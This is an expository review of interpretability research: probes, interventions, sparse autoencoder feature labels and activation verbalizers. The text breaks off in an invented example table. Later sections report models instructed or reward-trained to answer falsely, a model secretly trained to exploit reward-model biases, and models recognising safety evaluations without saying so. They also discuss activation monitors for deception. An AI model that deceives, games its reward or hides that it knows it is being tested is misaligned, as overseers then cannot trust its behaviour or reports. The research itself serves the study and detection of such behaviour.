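Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that "run" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in another. She takes sentences in which linguists have labelled every word's part of speech, feeds them to the model, and records one layer's activations for each word. Each word then comes with a list of numbers, h, often several hundred or more. A linear probe computes a score for each possible label,

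score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. The probe picks the label with the highest score. As with a decoder for brain scans, the researcher fits w and b on some examples and tests the probe on others. The model itself doesn't change. To predict a quantity such as a year, the probe needs only one weighted sum, and researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for.

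High probe accuracy means only that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label better than guessing would. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, and only the component of the activation vector h along w affects the probe's score. Most tests of whether the model uses this information change that component and leave the rest of h unchanged.

### Early doubts about probes

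An accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "the" might always get tag 12. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random tags. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Almost all of the improvement was on the random tags, so Hewitt and Liang recommend reporting the difference between the two scores, which they call *selectivity*.

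*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make a poor comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes, so the best probe for the control task only memorises each word's tag. Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them to check that its probes aren't just detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, and all 50 main probes passed.

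A selective probe still shows only that the information is in the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. These scores were within two percentage points of those for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

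Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with, which were trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell from 75–84 percent to 60–63 percent. A probe can therefore find information that a model inherited from an earlier task and doesn't need for its current one.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context, to test whether BERT used it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label, then let BERT finish its prediction from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of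 random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94 percent before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
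| Where phrases start | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Where phrases end | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but deleting them did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion. The part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses this information, since random deletions did much less harm. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at each word, and random deletion did nearly as much damage.

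These figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, while random deletions lowered it by less than half a point. Both sets of figures are for the last layer only, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier.

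### Deletion and interchange step by step

Take an activation with only two numbers, h = (2, 1), which a model computes for a sentence that mentions two people. A probe has found that the direction û = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, gives the number of people. Its reading is

û·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

For another sentence, which mentions five people, the activation is h′ = (3, 4) and the reading is 5.

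*Deletion* subtracts the part of h that lies along û:

h − (û·h)û = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The probe now reads 0. An *interchange intervention* replaces that part of h with the corresponding part of h′:

h + (û·h′ − û·h)û = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The probe now reads 5, but the part of the activation at right angles to û still comes from the first sentence. The researcher runs the rest of the model on the altered activation and looks at the output. Two possible readouts give very different results.

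| Readout weights | First sentence | Second sentence | First sentence after deletion | First sentence after interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 4 | 11 | −0.4 | 10.6 |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With weights of 1 and 2, the interchange moves the output almost all the way from 4 to 11, as it should if the model uses the number of people. With weights of 4 and −3, neither edit has any effect, because these weights are at right angles to û. The probe reads the number of people perfectly in both cases.

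Deletion resembles silencing part of a brain, except that it can remove one direction and leave the others intact. Interchange resembles writing a chosen pattern into neurons. Interchange is usually more informative because researchers can predict the particular output it should produce, whereas deletion sets the variable to zero, a value that may never normally occur in the model. Both tests need to be compared with equally large edits in random directions, and both can mislead depending on how the edit is made.

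A failure to change the output is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have a second copy of the variable in another direction. The probe may also have found a direction that predicts the variable but isn't the one the model uses.

### Energy in a simulated pendulum

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a small network to predict a pendulum's angle and speed a moment later from its current angle and speed. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. Liao and Cao then took pairs of states and replaced the energy reading of one with that of the other. The correlation between the difference in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. Edits along the energy direction changed the prediction no more than edits in a random direction did.

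This makes sense because the current angle and speed determine the next ones, and energy is a function of angle and speed, so it adds no information. The perfect R² is also less surprising than it looks, because weighted sums of many nonlinear units can approximate almost any smooth function of two numbers. A probe might therefore recover energy even if training had done nothing to encourage the network to represent it.

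Next, Liao and Cao kept the hidden layer fixed and trained a new output on it to predict the highest angle the pendulum would reach, which depends only on its energy. The same interchange now had a correlation of 0.97 with the output. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a variable. The experiment shows this for the readout but not for the hidden layer, which was the same both times. The hidden layer already contained usable information about energy, but the original network did not use it. Training the new output was like giving unit B in the toy network a weight of 1.

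They found much the same in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter network that other researchers trained to predict fluid flow. A probe recovered kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but the correlation after interchange was only 0.06 for the model's own predictions, compared with 0.85 for a new output trained to depend on the energy.

### Counting objects in images

Whether a model uses what a probe finds can depend as much on place and timing as on the task. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a set of activations, called a *token*, for each patch. One more token, the CLS token, collects information from the whole image, and the model computes its answer from that token.

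Huang and Chang ran the model on one image with two objects, A and B, and another with A alone. They then copied A's token from the first run into the second. A looks identical in both images, so this should change nothing if the token describes only A. But when they copied the token in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2.

| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on object tokens | low, but rising | above 90% |
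| Copying an object token changes the count | yes | no |
| Probe accuracy on the CLS token | rises above 90% | above 90% |
| Copying the CLS token changes the count | no | yes |

Someone relying on a probe would conclude that the object tokens matter in the final layers and not in the middle ones, when the reverse is true. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers the model is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. A transplanted CLS token has little effect at that stage because later layers add the real image's information to it. By the final layers the transfer is complete, and any information left in the object tokens no longer reaches the CLS token.

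The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, but the probes tested for the exact count, while copying replaced everything in a token. The middle-layer tokens may therefore influence the answer through something cruder than a count. In a test with three objects, copying one object's token into an image of that object alone raised the answer to 2, never to 3. The probes also had only 750 training images for tokens of 768 numbers each, so a lack of data could explain some of their poor performance in the middle layers.

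### Sudoku and mazes

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined a network of 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by revising two internal states over 16 rounds. By the last round of a Sudoku, linear probes could predict with about 88 percent accuracy whether the digit in a cell clashed with another in its row, column or box. Deleting the probe directions affected the solutions about as little as deleting random directions, even though a Sudoku solver would seem to need this information.

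The model did rely on the states themselves. It normally filled about 82 percent of cells correctly, and setting the high-level state to zero throughout lowered accuracy by 19 points. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced the high-level state at the last round with the one from a different Sudoku, accuracy fell by 67 points, and the answers shifted towards the other puzzle.

Probes also failed to show which state the model used to solve mazes. At the last round, a probe could tell whether the model had found a valid path almost as accurately from the low-level state (92 percent) as from the high-level state (96 percent). But swapping in another maze's low-level state from the fifth round onwards cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

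The model may still use clashes between digits. Rodrigues and Kang trained each probe five times with different random seeds and compared the resulting directions. For four of the maze variables, the probes were 78 to 85 percent accurate but pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine below 0.1 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The Sudoku probes agreed more, with a cosine of about 0.7. If many directions predict a variable, deleting one may leave the model with plenty of others. Repeated deletion, as used by Elazar and colleagues, would be a stronger test.

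### Probes that find the wrong direction

Haufe and colleagues showed that a decoder for brain recordings can give a large weight to a channel with no signal. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how a similar effect makes an accurate probe useless for interventions, even when the model uses the variable the probe decodes.

Describe the activations with axes along which they are uncorrelated. For a probe that predicts a quantity, the best weight on each axis is then

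weight = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activations on that axis and the target, v is their variance, and n is the number of examples. The penalty λ discourages large weights. Setting it to 0 gives an ordinary least-squares probe, and a positive value gives *ridge regression*.

Suppose the model uses an axis whose variance is 4 and whose covariance with the target is 1. Without a penalty, the probe gives this axis a weight of 0.25. Another axis, which the model ignores, has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. With 100 examples and a target variance of 1, a covariance that small typically arises by chance, but dividing it by the variance gives a weight of 10. The probe's direction then points almost entirely along the axis the model ignores. Activations hardly vary along that direction, so an interchange copies a negligible difference and the output stays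 the same. If the penalty λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01, and the probe points almost entirely along the axis the model uses.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model released in 2023, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They had the model complete a sentence saying that a person "was born in 19…" and checked which decade it favoured. They then replaced the probed part of one person's activations with the same part of another's and measured how far the model's answer was from the second person's decade. For comparison, they also trained a direction directly on the results of such swaps.

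| Direction | Error in decoding the year | Error after interchange | Angle to the direction trained on interchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on interchanges | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The errors after interchange are in squared decades. Intervening with the best decoder left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while the ridge probe, a worse decoder, roughly halved it. This reduced a typical miss from 3.7 decades to 2.7, so even the successful edit moved the answer only part of the way to the target.

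Testing the least-squares probe on new names would have revealed a problem, because its error rose from 0.05 on its training names to 0.38 on new ones. But testing on new data can miss the problem. In a small transformer that predicts sequences from a hidden three-state process, the least-squares probe decoded new sequences better than the ridge probe but had virtually no influence on the output. A single axis with almost no variance held 92 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight.

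Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen penalty strengths and kept the one that worked best in interventions; too strong a penalty made the results worse again. Ridge regression isn't guaranteed to find a direction the model uses, but their findings make it risky to conclude that a model doesn't use a variable just because intervening on one probe direction had no effect.

### Board states and grammar

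Some of the clearest evidence that models use what probes find comes from board games. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the model learned only to predict the next legal move. Probes could still recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on a chosen square. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

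This is a demanding test because changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal under the rules of the game. Damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves by accident.

Li and colleagues needed probes with a hidden layer, because linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white. Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well when trained to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "theirs" when white is, so a direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black from white instead. Editing along the new directions also changed the model's moves in the expected way.

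Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a language model trained on chess games also tracks the board, and that editing its internal representation of the board changes its play. Liao and Cao cite similar work on navigation and computer programs that combines probes with interventions.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) cites an older example from grammar. In a 2018 experiment, researchers trained a probe to read from a language model's activations whether a verb should be singular or plural. They then used the probe's errors to correct the activations as the model processed a sentence. This changed the model's behaviour and improved its predictions, so the probe must have found something that later processing used.

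### Countries, continents and occupations

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) compared decoding and control in four language models and five kinds of hierarchy, such as Tokyo being part of Japan and Japan part of Eastern Asia. The researchers approximated how the model turns its activations for "Tokyo" into its activations for "Japan" at a later layer, instead of fitting a probe to labels alone. They then ran this approximation backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan".

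A test might take the sentence "Paris is part of", subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. It counted as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table shows the models with the best and worst overall results for control.

| | Locations | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: decoding | 76% | 69% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
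| Llama 3.2 3B: control | 63% | 14% | 69% | 75% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B: decoding | 76% | 58% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B: control | 55% | 12% | 25% | 46% | 12% |

Control was possible in most settings. On a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, the edits succeeded 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.14 percent for random edits of the same size. But decoding accuracy did not reliably predict control. Both models in the table identified the right group for most organisms, yet edits succeeded five times as often in one as in the other.

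The measure of success is also fairly lenient, since "Germany" only has to score higher than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the intended answer was the model's top choice in 1 percent of cases before the edit and 31 percent after it.

The results also depended on how the researchers found a direction. On the same model, a standard linear classifier trained on the labels decoded 55 percent of cases and controlled 35 percent, while the method based on the model's own processing decoded 75 percent and controlled 56 percent. Directions learned from one kind of hierarchy often decoded another quite well but controlled it poorly. A probe may therefore pick up clues common to all hierarchies, while the model relies on clues specific to places or people.

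The edits sometimes changed related answers to match. When Sakata and colleagues changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also came to favour Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. This is better evidence of use than a single changed answer. But the model probably doesn't work out the region from the country and then the continent from the region. In Llama 3.1 8B, when an edit should have changed the country, region and continent, it changed the continent 63 percent of the time and the country only 30 percent. The direction for a country also seems to carry some information about its continent.

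### Truth and the answer "True"

A probe for truth would be especially useful if it revealed when a model was answering dishonestly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied one in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Deleting the whole direction changed 18.1 percent of the model's answers, so the direction has some causal influence, despite the paper's title.

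To find out which part of it mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They compared several groups of 16 features from the set of 16,384.

| What they deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output | 12.1% |
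| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Deleting the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading a lot but had a fairly small effect on the answers. Tiwari and colleagues changed many more answers by also considering how active each feature was. Deleting the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's reading changed 17.6 percent of answers. An aligned feature that rarely activates contributes little, so deleting it has little effect.

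They also tried another kind of probe, and its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 percent when they changed its penalty. But the features with the largest weights could change almost completely. In the most extreme comparison, two lists of the top 30 features shared only 7 percent of their combined entries. A list of a probe's most important features can therefore depend more on how someone trained the probe than on the model.

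The model may not use this direction as information about truth. When the researchers deleted the 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 12 percent of "True" answers became "False" but only 4 percent of "False" answers became "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The features may make the model favour the word "True" rather than represent whether the statement is true. Swapping their values between true and false statements would test this better than deleting them.

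*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in a model that had learned from reward training to answer falsely in one type of situation. A linear probe recovered the true answer perfectly. Adding the probe's direction at various strengths never produced a truthful answer in 1,000 trials per condition, though the edits in the main test were at most 8.6 percent of the activations' typical size. A model that gets a two-way question wrong every time must be using the truth somewhere, so the probe had decoded the right variable, even though adding its direction did not control that variable.

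### When does a model need the variable?

A model is more likely to use a variable if it needs that variable to get from input to output. To predict a legal move, the Othello model has to work out the state of the board from the list of earlier moves. The pendulum model, by contrast, already receives everything it needs, and energy is a by-product.

This is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. It is trained to predict text on every subject, so almost any fact about a sentence is useful somewhere. The training objective can explain why the model has the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it to answer a particular question. A direction may also control one output and not another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which swapping activations in a chain of reasoning changed which candidate answer the model mentioned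 next, but changed the final answer in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without a swap. The study's planned causal test had failed its own checks, so this is only a hint that the next mention and the final answer depend on different activations.

Liao and Cao tested twelve models on a task that a model could solve with either the intended variable or a shortcut that stopped working outside the training data. Probes recovered the intended variable from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but six of the models relied on the shortcut. Those six had an accuracy of 14 percent on new data where the shortcut failed, while the other six got everything right. Interchange interventions distinguished the two groups before the models were tested on the new data. The size of the interchange effect had a correlation of 0.97 with later accuracy, although most of that correlation comes from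 the gap between two tight clusters of models.

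## Do labels and descriptions of activations report the computation or the input?

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a variable in advance. Other tools start from the activations and leave the naming until later. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations, h, as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding h accurately from a few features, so each feature starts out as a direction with no name, and somebody has to work out what to call it.

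### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that an autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. Instead, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask a second language model what those passages have in common. Its answer becomes the label. They score the label by testing whether it helps a language model predict which other words or passages activate the feature.

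None of these steps uses the model's output. The label describes what the feature responds to, and so what it encodes. For unit B in the toy network, this procedure would produce the label "b is 1" and give it a perfect score, even though the readout gives the unit zero weight.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that a label should describe a feature's effect on the output as well as the inputs that activate it. One of their features is active mostly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model favour words about war. Either observation alone would be misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

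Two methods label a feature by its output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The highest and lowest scores show which words the feature would promote or suppress if it acted directly on the output. This is quick, but it skips the layers in between and works worse for features in early layers. The second sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which words' scores change most. This is an intervention, so it includes the effects of later layers.

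Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether each label described the inputs that activate the feature and whether it described the feature's effect on the output. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and some that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued a phrase such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label.

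On neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, input labels passed the input test 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 and 74 percent for the two kinds of output label. In the output test on autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge matched 49 percent of input labels and 55 to 57 percent of output labels to the right text, where guessing would give 33 percent. Combining input and output labels generally did best on both tests. The gap on the output test is modest and the test is noisy, but even the better labels often failed to identify what a feature did.

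The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features, and for 23 they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear relation.

Labels from inputs also depend on which texts the researcher used. Researchers call a feature "dead" if it never activates on any of these texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels to write new prompts for 1,850 dead features, and activated 62 percent of those in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in another part of the model. Usually a prompt of just one word or fragment was enough.

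### Features that respond and features that steer

The difference matters when people try to *steer* a model, which means amplifying a feature to push the output in a chosen direction, because they often choose the feature by the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score for how well it matches its inputs and an output score for its effect on the output, and finds that features with high output scores steer better. One feature responds strongly to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it at high strength makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from the word "primary", rather than write about primary things.

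Unlike unit B, this feature affects the output, but its label doesn't describe that effect. A feature that detects a word may be useful mainly for predicting the next word, which is usually a different one.

A feature could also fail to steer because the autoencoder has split a concept among several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour is not the best way to control it, and that features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. Someone who amplifies only one of them could underestimate how much the model relies on the concept.

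### Features from a network that has learned nothing

If labels describe only the input, a network that computes nothing useful should still yield good labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on several versions with random weights. Some of these versions were entirely random, and one kept its trained word vectors but had random weights everywhere else.

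Researchers labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and measured how well a language model could use the labels to tell which words activated each feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Other common measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how accurately it rebuilds the activations, were often similar too.

As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector in a trained model with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. Label scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks' features come from structure already in language, where any particular word is absent from most sentences. A network with random but fixed weights preserves this structure because it treats a word in a similar way each time it occurs. If "serendipitous" tends to push the activations in its own direction, the autoencoder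 can find that direction, and the label "the word serendipitous" will score well. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks might amplify this structure or create some of their own, and they leave open which explanation is right.

Hewitt and Liang use random tags to detect a probe that learns the task by itself. Similarly, labeling features in a model with random weights shows how high a label can score when the model has learned nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to a learned computation.

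This doesn't mean the features of trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't think they are. They also measured how many different words activate each feature, using the entropy of its activity across words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from early layers to late ones, as you would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth, a difference that the usual scores don't show.

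Other results also limit the problem. Label scores were noticeably lower for random versions of the smaller Pythia models than for the trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Useful ideas in chess, such as a fork, don't correspond to a single rare symbol in the input, so a network probably has to compute them before an autoencoder can find them. Arguably, the autoencoder also works correctly on the random networks, because they preserve information about words and its features reflect that information accurately.

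### Asking a language model to read activations

A label has to fit one feature on every input, whereas a newer family of methods describes one set of activations on one input. The researcher takes activations from a *target* model and inserts them into a second language model, the *verbalizer*, which is often a copy of the first. In Patchscopes, the verbalizer receives the activations at one word of the input, along with a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and completes the sentence. *LatentQA* first trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations, so that people can ask it open-ended questions.

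The target model may have computed the verbalizer's answer, the activations may contain enough of the original text for the verbalizer to work it out, or the verbalizer may already know it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged" to mean information that you can get by looking inside the target model but not by prompting it and reading its replies.

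Researchers began with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. They took the activations from a text that mentioned the country or athlete. As a control, they gave the same language model the text and the question without any activations.

| Average accuracy on six kinds of fact | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
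| *LatentQA* method | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question, no activations | 64% | 68% |

Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. (The comparison was generous to Patchscopes, which produces one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them was right.)

Next, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. They gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which had no access to the activations. It averaged 64 percent, the same as the *LatentQA* method. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to explain the method's success on these questions, but we can't determine from these questions whether the verbalizer actually works by recovering the text.

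In a harder test, researchers trained the target model on facts about invented people and checked whether a verbalizer that had never seen those facts could find them in the activations. In the first version, the facts fitted people's names, so a name was a clue to the person's country, and the *LatentQA* method got the country right 72 percent of the time. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and accuracy fell to 3 percent. The verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so it seems to have been guessing from the names. In the third, the names and the answers were all made up, and both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact, although the target model had learned them.

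Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts too. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, *LatentQA* now got 24 percent right and Patchscopes 35 percent. When they replaced the target with a model that had never seen the facts, the averages were 27 and 37 percent. Accuracy did not fall, so the answers must have come largely from the verbalizer.

The zero scores are less conclusive than they look. In the later experiments, each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, so guessing from the list would get 10 percent or more. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25 percent, so perhaps the activations contained little about these facts in a readable form. A model doesn't have to retrieve someone's favourite drink every time it reads their name, and if it didn't, even a faithful verbalizer would have had little to report. For future work, Li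 and colleagues propose a cleaner test, using questions that the two models answer differently when given the same text. If the target's activations changed the verbalizer's answer to match the target's, the text and the verbalizer's own knowledge couldn't easily explain the change.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

The most developed answer since then comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One turns a vector of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* puts it, nobody can check a description directly, so a good description is one that leads to an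 accurate reconstruction. The measure is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

Initial training on summaries of text gets the two copies to about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Accurate reconstruction is demanding, but it doesn't distinguish a description of the computation from a description of the input. A verbalizer could do well by quoting the input, because the input produced the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quoting, though the descriptions are too short to reproduce the long texts used in training. The score also weights information by how much it makes the activations vary rather than by how much it affects the output. If the readout ignored unit B, a description would still need to include B's value for a perfect score. A small difference in the activations that decided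 the answer might hardly affect the score.

The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. However, they accept that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all of these tests, the same weakness Li and colleagues found in earlier tests.

The researchers' interventions are better evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. In about half the attempts, the second line ended with a rhyme that fit the edited description, such as "mouse" or "house".

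This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference as before, which produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model seems to have used the information about the reward to choose its answer. The result supports the part of the description that the researchers edited, but they didn't test the rest.

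### Signs that a model recognises a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognised a safety test without mentioning it. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses showed recognition in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned it in writing. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions met the same criterion, and both were about designing evaluations.

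Much of this could come from the input. Benchmark questions have a recognisable style, which the verbalizer might pick up from the text encoded in the activations. In a better test, the researchers kept the prompts the same and added a vector to the activations that stood for "this is a test". References to evaluation became more common in all six evaluations, and less common when they subtracted the vector. So the descriptions track something in the activations, although the change may also have affected the text of the responses. Whether the recognition changed what the model did is a separate question.

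In another experiment, Claude-based agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known biases in its reward system. The model had learned about the biases from documents describing a fictitious research paper. Agents that could read the verbalizer's descriptions of its activations sometimes found the root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model, so it had learned about the fictitious paper too, and the information in its descriptions could have come from either model. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to one who wants to know what the model represented when it gave a particular answer.

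The descriptions also contain many false statements about the input, and training didn't make these rarer. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for statements about the text. They apply the same rules of thumb to statements about the model's reasoning, which they can't check in the same way, and recommend confirming anything important by another method. For example, when Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

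Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only the written reasoning may miss more. The team has also shifted from mainly seeking a full account of a model's mechanisms towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

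### How much a labelled feature tells you

Suppose a monitor tracks a feature labeled "deception". Concluding from the feature's activity that the model is deceiving someone is a reverse inference, like inferring love from activity in the insula. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the activity supports that conclusion. The numbers in this example are invented.

A model writes 100,000 responses. It deceives the user in 100 of them, and another 1,000 are honest replies to requests for stories about liars. The researcher can set a low or high threshold for counting the feature as active.

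| Invented example | Number of responses | Active, low threshold | Active, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deceives the user | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Story about a liar | 1,000 | 900 | 600 |
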